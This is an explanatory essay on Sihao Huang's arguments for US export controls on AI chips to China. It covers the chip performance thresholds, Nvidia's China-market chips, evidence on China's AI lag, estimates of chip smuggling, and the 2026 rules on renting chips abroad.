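# Sihao Huang on US chip export controls and the use of a computing lead over China

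## Who Sihao Huang is and which export controls he is writing about

Sihao Huang researches semiconductors and US–China relations, and has worked on chip policy at RAND, an American policy research institute. He writes about export controls, which are government rules that bar the sale of listed goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. Since 7 October 2022, the United States has applied such rules to the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, to hold back China's most powerful AI.

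The controls target compute, the computing power that developers use to train AI models on data and to run the finished models, which is called inference. Training and inference both depend mostly on specialised chips, and a developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) links thousands of them into one cluster. Huang estimated in July 2024 that Nvidia, an American company, had more than 90 percent of the market for these chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes them for Nvidia and needs machines from the Dutch firm ASML to do so. A government with influence over these few companies can therefore influence who gets compute, but nobody has comparable control over data or talented engineers.

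Huang came to the subject from engineering. He was born in Guangzhou, grew up in Singapore and later moved to New York. According to MIT Physics, he started a spacecraft company, Aphelion Orbitals, before studying physics and electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with a minor in political science. There he worked on the design of superconducting quantum processors and then on the statistical physics of political polarisation, according to Schwarzman College's *Sihao Huang* (2022). He spent the academic year 2022–23 in Beijing researching Chinese industrial policy. During that year, the US introduced its first AI chip controls and OpenAI released ChatGPT. A Marshall Scholarship then took him to Oxford for a doctorate in politics and international relations. By mid-2024 he was also a technology and security policy fellow at RAND and was helping to run a "track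 two" dialogue on AI between Americans and Chinese who hold no government office. He still takes chips apart himself, using a metallurgical microscope.

Huang makes his public case for the controls mainly in two texts. The first is *China goes on the offensive in the chip war* (Huang and Drexel, 2023), which laid out a policy programme in the magazine Foreign Affairs on 11 October 2023. His co-author, Bill Drexel, was then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The second is *Sihao Huang on the risk that US–China AI competition leads to war* (Rodriguez, 2024), a long podcast interview from July 2024 for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems. In January 2025, Huang and Lennart Heim, a specialist in compute policy, also wrote a blog post about the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to *Analysts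 debate export-control strategy* (2025), a news digest from that month, they argued that press coverage of DeepSeek overlooked the complexity of compute access and export controls.

As of July 2024, Huang thinks the controls measurably slow China's most advanced AI but are an incomplete solution that Washington must keep revising as China adapts. He also thinks the United States should talk to China about AI safety while it holds the lead.

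### The programme in Foreign Affairs

The article takes its central image from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who had described American policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few technologies. Huang and Drexel accept this approach for part of the chip industry and reject it for the rest, based on how the industry is divided.

Engineers sort chips by process node, a label in nanometres for the generation of manufacturing used. A smaller number roughly means denser circuits and a more powerful chip. AI chips and smartphone processors are made with the newest, or leading-edge, processes. Legacy chips are made with older processes and go into cars, appliances, industrial equipment and weapons. The term "legacy" is slightly misleading, since some of these chips, such as the microwave circuits in 5G networks, are the best of their kind.

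Huang and Drexel want export controls on leading-edge chip technology kept and extended. Two months before they wrote, Huawei had released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor. They concluded that restrictions on chipmaking equipment mattered more than before, though some observers took the phone as proof that the controls had failed. They asked the Commerce Department to watch for loopholes and to extend controls to the components China would need to build its own advanced lithography tools. Lithography prints circuit patterns onto silicon, and its most advanced form uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, on machines that only ASML sells. Because Chinese firms adapt fast, Huang and Drexel preferred too much restriction to too little, within a narrow range of technologies.

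They also wanted to weaken China's incentive to make such chips. They proposed building mechanisms into the hardware that would stop a chip from running prohibited applications. If that worked, American firms could sell leading-edge chips to China for legitimate uses, and Washington would keep its leverage over supply. In October 2023 they hoped future engineering would make this possible, but the article gives no design for it.

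Huang and Drexel thought export controls on legacy chips would fail because the market is vast and has no clear chokepoint. Trying to impose them would spread distrust in international markets, weaken US leverage over time and give Chinese firms even more reason to press ahead. But they also saw a danger in letting China dominate the market. Shortages of cheap chips had disrupted carmakers during the pandemic, and a dominant China could withhold parts for energy infrastructure or use chips inside smart devices for spying. Chinese companies already held more than three-quarters of the world market for the chips that connect such devices. New Chinese factories were also making legacy chips on 12-inch silicon wafers, which have more than twice the area of the 8-inch wafers common in American plants and so lower the cost per chip. Huang and Drexel proposed securing other suppliers, with India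 and Mexico as partners. They also wanted the Federal Communications Commission to inspect foreign components more closely and a working group at the Department of Homeland Security to find critical dependencies. Their evidence here concerns market share and factory capacity. They present sabotage and a deliberate supply cut-off as possibilities, and cite no past case of either.

The remaining part of the programme is chip design, which the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had largely passed over in its effort to revive American manufacturing. China buys more chips than any other country, and its design firms can work closely with customers at home. American sanctions had, if anything, helped those firms, because Chinese buyers who once avoided local start-ups now saw foreign suppliers as the greater risk. Huang and Drexel proposed public investment, modelled on a 2018 Pentagon programme to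 automate parts of chip design, and shared standards that would keep customers using American products.

Each time China finds a way around the controls, the list of restricted parts and tools grows, so the "small yard" of restricted technologies does not stay small. The authors acknowledged that restricting more technologies would force hard choices between economic and security interests, but they set no limit on how far the controls should extend.

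### How the rules measure a chip

The article focused on chipmaking and did not discuss a gap that had opened in the rules on finished chips. The Commerce Department moved to close that gap on 17 October 2023, six days after publication.

Huang told 80,000 Hours that the US controls began around 2017 and 2018 with measures against individual companies such as Huawei, and that the US then joined the Netherlands in stopping sales of EUV machines to China. The October 2022 controls widened the restrictions on equipment and materials and set the first general limit on AI chips.

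That limit applied only to chips that met two conditions. First, the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, had to be at least 4,800. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Multiplying by it puts operations on numbers of different lengths on one scale, since a chip can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Second, the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions narrowly. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Its successor, the H100, met both easily.

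Link speed seemed a sensible thing to measure because no single chip can train a frontier model. Developers divide the work among thousands of chips, which must keep passing intermediate results to one another. If the links are slow, expensive processors sit idle. Huang read the policy as intended to let China run shopping recommendations and TikTok but make it hard for China to assemble the clusters that frontier AI needs.

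Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. It cut the speed of their links to 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit, but did not reduce their performance on AI arithmetic. In the interview, Huang described the H800 as an H100 with some cores disabled. That description fits the later H20 better; Nvidia rated the H800 and H100 the same for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Good engineers could work around the slower links. Huang said in 2024 that Chinese developers had built fairly efficient training clusters from these chips, and he named DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen among the results.

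The October 2023 update therefore dropped link speed and relied on two other measures. Total processing performance is operations per second times bit length. Performance density, which Huang calls "compute density", is that total divided by the area of the chip's logic die, the silicon that does the calculating. Any data-centre chip with a total of 4,800 or more now needed a licence for export to China, and both the A800 and the H800 were over that line. The density measure was meant to stop sellers from evading the rule by offering smaller chips that each stayed under the limit, which buyers could then combine. A chip with a total as low as 1,600 therefore came under the same restriction if its density was 5.92 or higher. The update also set lighter requirements for a lower tier of chips, those with a total of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a total of at least 1,600 and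 a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia rates the fastest version of its H100, for example, at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives roughly 15,800, more than three times the limit. Dividing that by the die's area, 814 square millimetres (Huang said "about 800"), gives a density of about 19.4.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion such operations. Its total is 148 × 16, or 2,368, 32 short of 2,400. Nvidia used the same large die with many of its cores switched off. The whole area still counts, so the density also falls, to 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have put the chip in the lower tier by the other route. Given such thin margins, Nvidia almost certainly designed the chip around the text of the rule.

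| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | Total processing performance | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under the 2022 limit on AI chips? | Under the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | about 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | about 2,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
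| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | No | No |

The H20 is a weak chip for training because it does 15 percent as much arithmetic per second as the H100. But its memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from memory, is higher than the H100's, and the 2023 update did not limit bandwidth.

Memory bandwidth matters for inference because a language model produces its answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read through the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. For a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each, the H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read those 70 gigabytes, and the H100 about 21. The arithmetic for one token, at roughly two operations per parameter, takes the H20 only half a millisecond, so having fewer cores hardly slows it. For a single user, the H20 produces about 57 tokens a second, compared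 with the H100's 48.

The comparison changes when a company serves many people at once, because a chip can read the parameters once for a whole batch of requests but must do the arithmetic for each one. On the same simplified count, the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic capacity at around 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 at nearly 300. Long conversations make memory speed matter more again, because the chip must also fetch each user's earlier text from memory. Huang's judgement that the H20 is very good for inference holds up, though how good depends on the workload.

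Huang concluded from this history that the controls are hard to target. He told 80,000 Hours that they are meant to deny China capabilities that threaten human rights or American security, while leaving its ordinary economy alone. Regulators therefore have to separate harmful computing from harmless computing, but they can only do so through hardware specifications. The right specification also changes as engineers change how they train and run models. He pointed to techniques such as "mixture of experts", in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which reduce the arithmetic and leave memory as the tighter constraint. Washington has kept adjusting its measures. JD Supra describes an American chip tariff of January 2026 with bands for memory bandwidth as well as processing performance. In the same month, Mayer Brown (2026) reported, the Commerce Department eased its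 licensing policy for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic and has faster memory than the H20.

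## Whether the controls slow Chinese frontier AI

Huang's case for the controls starts from his view that in 2024 China was behind in general-purpose AI mainly because it lacked compute. Chinese developers had good researchers and engineers, he told 80,000 Hours, and sometimes had a key idea as early as anyone. His example was a start-up from Tsinghua University whose team had published a design close to the one behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The team worked on still images before video because images need less computing power, and it had neither OpenAI's data nor its infrastructure.

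In mid-2023 Huang heard about the chip shortage from engineers in Beijing. Labs were building clusters out of older and newer Nvidia processors, Huawei chips and gaming graphics cards. The engineers had to rewrite drivers, the software that controls each chip, to make the parts work together. The systems still crashed every few days and lost training progress. Huang blamed the controls, which is only partly fair, because Nvidia could not meet demand anywhere that year and American start-ups were also waiting for chips.

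A year later several Chinese labs had enough hardware to train models close to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Most of it consisted of Nvidia chips bought before the controls and less powerful versions made for China. Four or five companies were each training such a model with their own limited supply, rather than pooling their chips for a single large run, as one might expect in a communist state. Huang left open whether any of them could reach the level of a GPT-5 or GPT-6. By then American companies were discussing clusters that would cost $10 billion or even $100 billion and use chips that China could not buy or make.

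Huang put China "about 1.5 years or two years behind", counting from the middle or end of 2022, when he thought OpenAI had trained GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, dates GPT-4's release to 14 March 2023, 16 months before the interview. Huang's method overstates the lag because it compares when OpenAI trained its model with when Chinese firms released theirs, though those firms had also finished training some time before release. Later measurements compare release dates, so a lag of 16 months is the better baseline for judging what happened next.

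### Making the chips at home

Imported chips mattered this much because Chinese factories could not replace them. In 2024 the most advanced Chinese process was 7 nanometres, which the rest of the world had reached in 2018. Huang thought the best Chinese AI processors were closer to Nvidia's A100, from 2020, than to the H100. Many of the chips on each silicon wafer also did not work. He estimated that China produced between a hundredth and a tenth as many wafers at 7 nanometres or better as the rest of the world.

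He expected that limit to hold for several years. Chinese factories depended on machines they had bought from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States before the rules tightened, and could not yet build their own. He thought the factories might well reach 5 nanometres with this equipment, but that the yield was uncertain.

Huang was much less sure about 2030 and after, and thought China could probably make advanced chips by then if it gave AI top priority. One route is to build EUV machines. Besides copying ASML's design, China would need the machines that polish the mirrors, the precision bearings inside those machines, and the rest of a supply chain that now runs through half a dozen rich countries. The other route is to avoid EUV. In the late 1990s the chip industry chose EUV over x-rays, ion beams and electron beams, based on what it knew then, and China might find that one of the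 abandoned options now suits it better.

Huang argued that Beijing could afford the first route by comparing the $10–20 billion that the West spent on developing EUV with some $500 billion for the Apollo programme. His Apollo figure is too high. NASA spent about $26 billion at the time, or $250–300 billion in recent dollars, but EUV still cost less than a tenth as much. The comparison is little help in estimating how long the route would take, though, and money was already available. China's national chip funds had put in more than $100 billion by 2024. Not all of the public money went into chips, and the city government of Wuhan lost between $2 billion and $8 billion on a factory project. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet printed a working chip. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date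 for that, and Huang's uncertainty begins at about the same time.

He also described one way China could take the lead in AI with less compute. In this scenario, larger models stop bringing large improvements, and American investors lose interest. Chinese companies, meanwhile, earn money from AI they have built deeply into shops and services, such as the Beijing supermarkets where Huang could pay by looking at a camera. Their profits fund research into other methods, such as computing modelled on the brain, in which China has long been strong, and one of these methods succeeds. He called this path "a narrow one" and would not bet on it.

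### The case that the controls backfire

Critics can accept all of this about scarcity and still think the policy is a mistake. Before the controls, Chinese companies that needed AI chips bought Nvidia's, because they were better and came with software that engineers already knew. With few outside customers, Huawei had little income or feedback to help it improve its chips. Banning the better product gives Huawei a captive market, and every Chinese engineer who learns to program Huawei's chips makes them easier for the next company to adopt. Meanwhile, Nvidia loses revenue that would have paid for research. Sihao Huang and Drexel had conceded the point about Chinese chip designers in 2023.

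Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of this view. In October 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. He has an interest in selling to China, but Nvidia has really lost market share there.

The critics' favourite example is DeepSeek. In December 2024 the company reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips for about $5.6 million in computing time, not counting earlier experiments. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a sixth of GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵. Yet the March 2025 version of V3 scores 136.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, compared with 125.8 for the original GPT-4. If a shortage of chips led DeepSeek to train more efficiently, the controls made a competitor stronger.

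DeepSeek is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks, though scarcity probably did improve its engineering. It trained V3 on the H800, a strong chip that the first version of the rules allowed, so V3 does not show what a skilled team can do without good hardware. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the embargo on advanced chips was. American developers have also built similarly efficient models. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, at 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations and a score of 139.6, and DeepSeek's V3.1, released the same month, at 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations and 138.5. American developers can use the same techniques with far more compute.

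Epoch AI's list also contains the most direct sign that compute was holding Chinese developers back. It estimates that nearly all the main models DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot released between December 2024 and November 2025 were trained with 3.4 to 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 three years earlier. The exception is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵. The estimate for Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is 3.5 × 10²⁶, about 80 times the figure for Moonshot's best model of that year. Some Chinese firms may have kept their models small to make them cheap to run, but it is hard to believe that all of them chose not to train a larger one.

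Chinese-made chips had not filled the shortfall either. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions of more powerful ones. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, rejected Jensen Huang's claim that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. In a later analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimated that the total computing power of Huawei's 2025 output was about 5 percent of Nvidia's, and expected the share to fall to about 2 percent by 2027. He expected Huawei to make more chips each year, but Nvidia's output to grow faster and its chips to improve more. McGuire is defending a policy he helped to run, but Kessler's figure also suggests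 that Huawei was far behind Nvidia.

These estimates suggest that the ban on chips creates demand for Huawei's products, while the ban on equipment limits how many Huawei can supply. The argument that the controls backfire would be much stronger against a ban on chips alone. The estimates do not fully refute the critics, because whether the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency depends on how Huawei would have done without them, which a comparison with Nvidia cannot show. Beijing was also spending heavily on chips years before October 2022.

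### The gap in late 2026

Sihao Huang said in July 2024 that China was "not closing in on the US and UK very fast", and that its models had not reached the level of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May. Five months later, DeepSeek V3 scored within 1.5 points of GPT-4o on a composite of four tests calculated by SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. Huang's open question about GPT-5 was also answered when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4 in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old (CAISI 2026).

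Other measurements give a shorter lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, covers models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and most leading American ones are not. For each open model, the study finds the day a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so the result depends partly on the date of measurement.

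| Source and date | What it compares | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models from any country | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models | Nine benchmarks, two of them non-public | About 8 months |
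| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and proprietary models | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On DeepSeek's own published results, V4 was only about two months behind. In CAISI's tests, it nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a mathematics competition, with 97 percent against 100, but scored 44 percent against 78 on a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private. Developers can tune a model towards published questions, sometimes without meaning to. Sihao Huang gave this warning in 2024 about Baidu's claim that its chatbot equalled GPT-4. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, so it has some interest in finding a large gap,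 but it settled on its tests before it saw the results.

CAISI's method also shows what the eight-month gap means in practice. It calculates the chance that model *i* solves task *j* as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. On the published scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times V4's (3^2.3). On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

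The gap also differs by subject. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Shen reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) that analysts were describing the gap in weeks. That month, the British and American government institutes tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

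On all of these measures, the lag is shorter than the 16 months of mid-2024, so Sihao Huang underestimated how fast China would close it. But a lag in months can shrink while the difference in ability stays the same or grows. On Epoch AI's index, the American frontier rose from 125.8 in March 2023 to 154.0 in November 2025, or about 0.9 points a month. At that pace, the average Chinese lag of seven months equaled about six points. The four-month lag of open models in 2026 equals eight points, according to Epoch AI, because progress has sped up. The comparison is rough, since one figure is for Chinese models and the other is for open ones. American labs may also have stronger unreleased models, which none of these measures would count.

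### Why the gap cannot settle the question

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, which is the comparison needed to know their effect. OpenAI had finished or nearly finished training GPT-4 when the October 2022 controls came in, so the controls did not cause China's long lag after its release. The lag then shrank while the controls were in force, but this does not show that they failed, because it might have shrunk faster or disappeared without them.

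Other factors were also changing. Chinese labs had stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips, and they could also train their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, though it was arguing for penalties on the practice and "much" is not a measured share. Still, distillation lets a lab acquire abilities developed with someone else's compute. That would let a follower stay only a few months behind but would not help it get ahead, and up to the end of 2025 every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index was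 American.

Compute alone does not decide the ranking either. Amazon can buy any chip it wants, yet Raschka puts its open model Ergo 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Comparing the best models also does not show how much computing a country can do. A country with few chips may train an excellent model and still be unable to run it for many users or run many experiments for the next one. The controls could have a large effect on this capacity that no benchmark would detect.

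A sudden change in access to chips would give better evidence, and one began in November 2026, when the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses that access entirely. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was already late.

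OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation at the same time, so a general slowdown in 2027 could have either cause. Comparing Chinese companies with one another would help show which. All of them lose access to American models' answers, but only those that relied on foreign data centres also lose chips. If those companies fall further behind rivals with large clusters at home, compute is the more likely cause. If they all slow down equally, distillation probably mattered more than Sihao Huang argues.

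## Smuggling, rented chips and legal sales

Chinese companies still get American compute in three ways: they rent chips in foreign data centres, obtain restricted chips smuggled into China, and buy the chips that the US government permits. Sihao Huang told 80,000 Hours in July 2024 that US export controls are "not a complete solution" and that keeping them up to date would take a lot of resources.

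### Harmless and harmful uses

Huang's own examples show that his distinction between harmless and harmful AI is hard to enforce by limiting chips. He described Chinese camera software that can follow a person through a city by clothing or gait, without seeing a face. Running such a system is inference, just as recommending a video is, and the same chip can do both. Some dangerous systems also take relatively little compute to train. Huang pointed out that the largest biological design tools need far less than leading language models, so China already had enough chips to train them.

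The first AI chip controls focused on training, but Huang saw two ways China could get a frontier model without training one. It could download an American model whose developer had published its parameters, or it could steal the parameters of a closed model. It would then need chips only for inference, and the H20, which the US still allowed China to buy in 2024, was well suited to that.

Inference became more important soon after the interview. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so each answer takes much more computing. Developers train such models partly by letting them attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Producing those attempts is also inference, so a chip that regulators considered poor for training can now do a good part of the training work. This made the H20 more useful for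 frontier AI than regulators assumed when they set the 2023 limits.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Huang estimated in 2024 that tens of thousands of restricted A100 and H100 chips, worth perhaps close to $1 billion, had entered China illegally, though he warned that the error bars were "pretty big". His two figures are consistent with each other. One smuggler's order for servers containing 2,400 H100s was worth $120 million, or $50,000 a chip, and at that price $1 billion buys 20,000 chips.

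That order appears in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study from the think tank where Bill Drexel worked in 2023. Its median estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers could not count the chips, so they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each unknown quantity, such as the number of front companies or the size of their orders, and calculates how many chips would reach China. In the model, some smugglers use shell companies to buy small lots from resellers in other countries. Others set up a real cloud business, buy in bulk from server makers and send part of the purchase to China.

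The researchers took these values from reported cases where they could, but the range is wide because there were few such cases. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock listed implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though they considered this data unreliable. Huang's figure lies within the CNAS range. It covers an earlier period, everything up to mid-2024, but the median suggests that his figure was probably too low.

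Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for Epoch AI, compares the two countries' customs records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, because a smuggler has reason to hide the destination from Malaysian officials but much less reason to hide the goods from Chinese ones. The $3.2 billion gap would equal 64,000 H100s at $50,000 each, or about 95,000 at $34,000, roughly what one large Singaporean buyer paid. Some of the servers may have contained no AI chips, and countries often record goods in transit differently, both of which could make the estimate too high. But it also leaves out any chips smuggled by other routes.

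Court cases give a lower but better-supported number. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that American prosecutors charged eleven people in cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026, and that two have pleaded guilty. At the same two prices, the $974 million in these cases would buy 19,000 to 29,000 chips. That is close to Huang's estimate for all smuggling up to 2024, and prosecutors presumably catch only some of the smugglers.

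### Megaspeed and the problem of enforcement

In the cases Faisal describes, a front company buys the hardware legally in the United States, the paperwork names a customer who never receives it, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the shipment on to China. One alleged front was a Tampa company called Janford Realtor, which a good check on the buyer might have caught.

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, is suspected of smuggling chips in a way that would be much harder to catch. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. It put servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found only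 about 86,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but gave no number. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

A company with real data centres and paying customers has a good reason to order thousands of chips, so the seller may never know if someone later moves part of the order to China. Electricity use can reveal the diversion. Grunewald describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred. Other chips may reach China with less disguise. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese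 government records to trace likely purchases by universities.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, has little money for such checks. CNAS put BIS's annual enforcement budget at $55 million in 2025, and the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases at $140 million. In November 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) still found a large gap between the bureau's funds and the value of the trade. Huang was right that the controls need a lot of resources, and by this measure they have not had enough.

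CNAS also proposed software that would let an owner prove that a chip is outside China. One method times how long the chip takes to answer a signed message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, too close to be in mainland China. This would have quickly settled the question of Megaspeed's missing chips, but it would not have shown who was using the others.

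### Renting chips abroad

Neither of Sihao Huang's two main texts discusses rented chips. In 2023 he and Drexel expected Chinese companies to get around the controls by building their own supply chains, finding other ways to reach similar capabilities, or obtaining restricted technology illegally. Their request that the Commerce Department watch for loopholes was about Chinese chip manufacturing.

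Renting chips remotely was legal because the rules dealt with goods, software and technology that someone sends or transfers. When an engineer in Shenzhen uses a chip in Malaysia over the internet, the chip stays in Malaysia. In January 2009 BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Grunewald notes that the arrangement was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. That condition was hard to judge in Megaspeed's case because Alibaba reportedly lent the company money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, which made Alibaba look a little like the owner of the chips it was renting.

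ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, puts the foreign computing power available to China in 2026 at the equivalent of 1 million H100s. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million, but it dates from October 2026, before Washington changed the rules.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presented it as treating remote access more like physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule works by controlling the supply of chips to data centres. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The same applies if the operator takes on such customers later. Data centres that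 already serve them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies.

"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, counted across all the data centres an operator has linked. One H100 has about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is enough for useful work. DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, which 760 chips could supply in five months. Training a model on the scale of xAI's Grok 3 would take the same chips about 37 years, assuming they reach 40 percent of their rated speed. The threshold is therefore a fairly sensible place to separate small developers from the frontier, at least for training.

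There is also an exception for commercial recommenders, the systems that choose which products or videos to show people. This exception comes closer than any earlier limit to the line Sihao Huang wanted, because it depends on what the customer does with the chip. It will be hard to police, because an operator has to find out what its customer is running, and the customer can load a different program on the same chips within minutes.

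BIS also added a general licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excluded American companies. The requirement addresses smuggling as well as renting, since most known smuggling routes run through Southeast Asia. BIS can withdraw or weaken all of these rules without Congress. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, but in mid-November the Senate was still considering its own proposals.

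Moonshot reportedly fears that its releases would be much slower without remote access to chips. This is the best available sign of how much one leading developer depends on rented chips, though a company facing new restrictions has some reason to exaggerate the harm. Moonshot may also rent banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, according to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites, but it disputes the filings.

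### Selling chips openly

American policy on legal sales changed several times in 2025. In April the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped its sale to China. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. By then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the chip, and China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contained tracking features or a remote off switch. Sihao Huang and Drexel's 2023 article had raised the idea of selling China chips with built-in limits on their use, but buyers who suspect such limits may refuse the chips.

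In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The rule that followed, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with total processing performance under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is below both limits. Its processing performance is about 15,800, almost seven times the H20's, and its bandwidth is about 4,800 gigabytes a second. The rule's bandwidth limit is well above the H20's 4,000.

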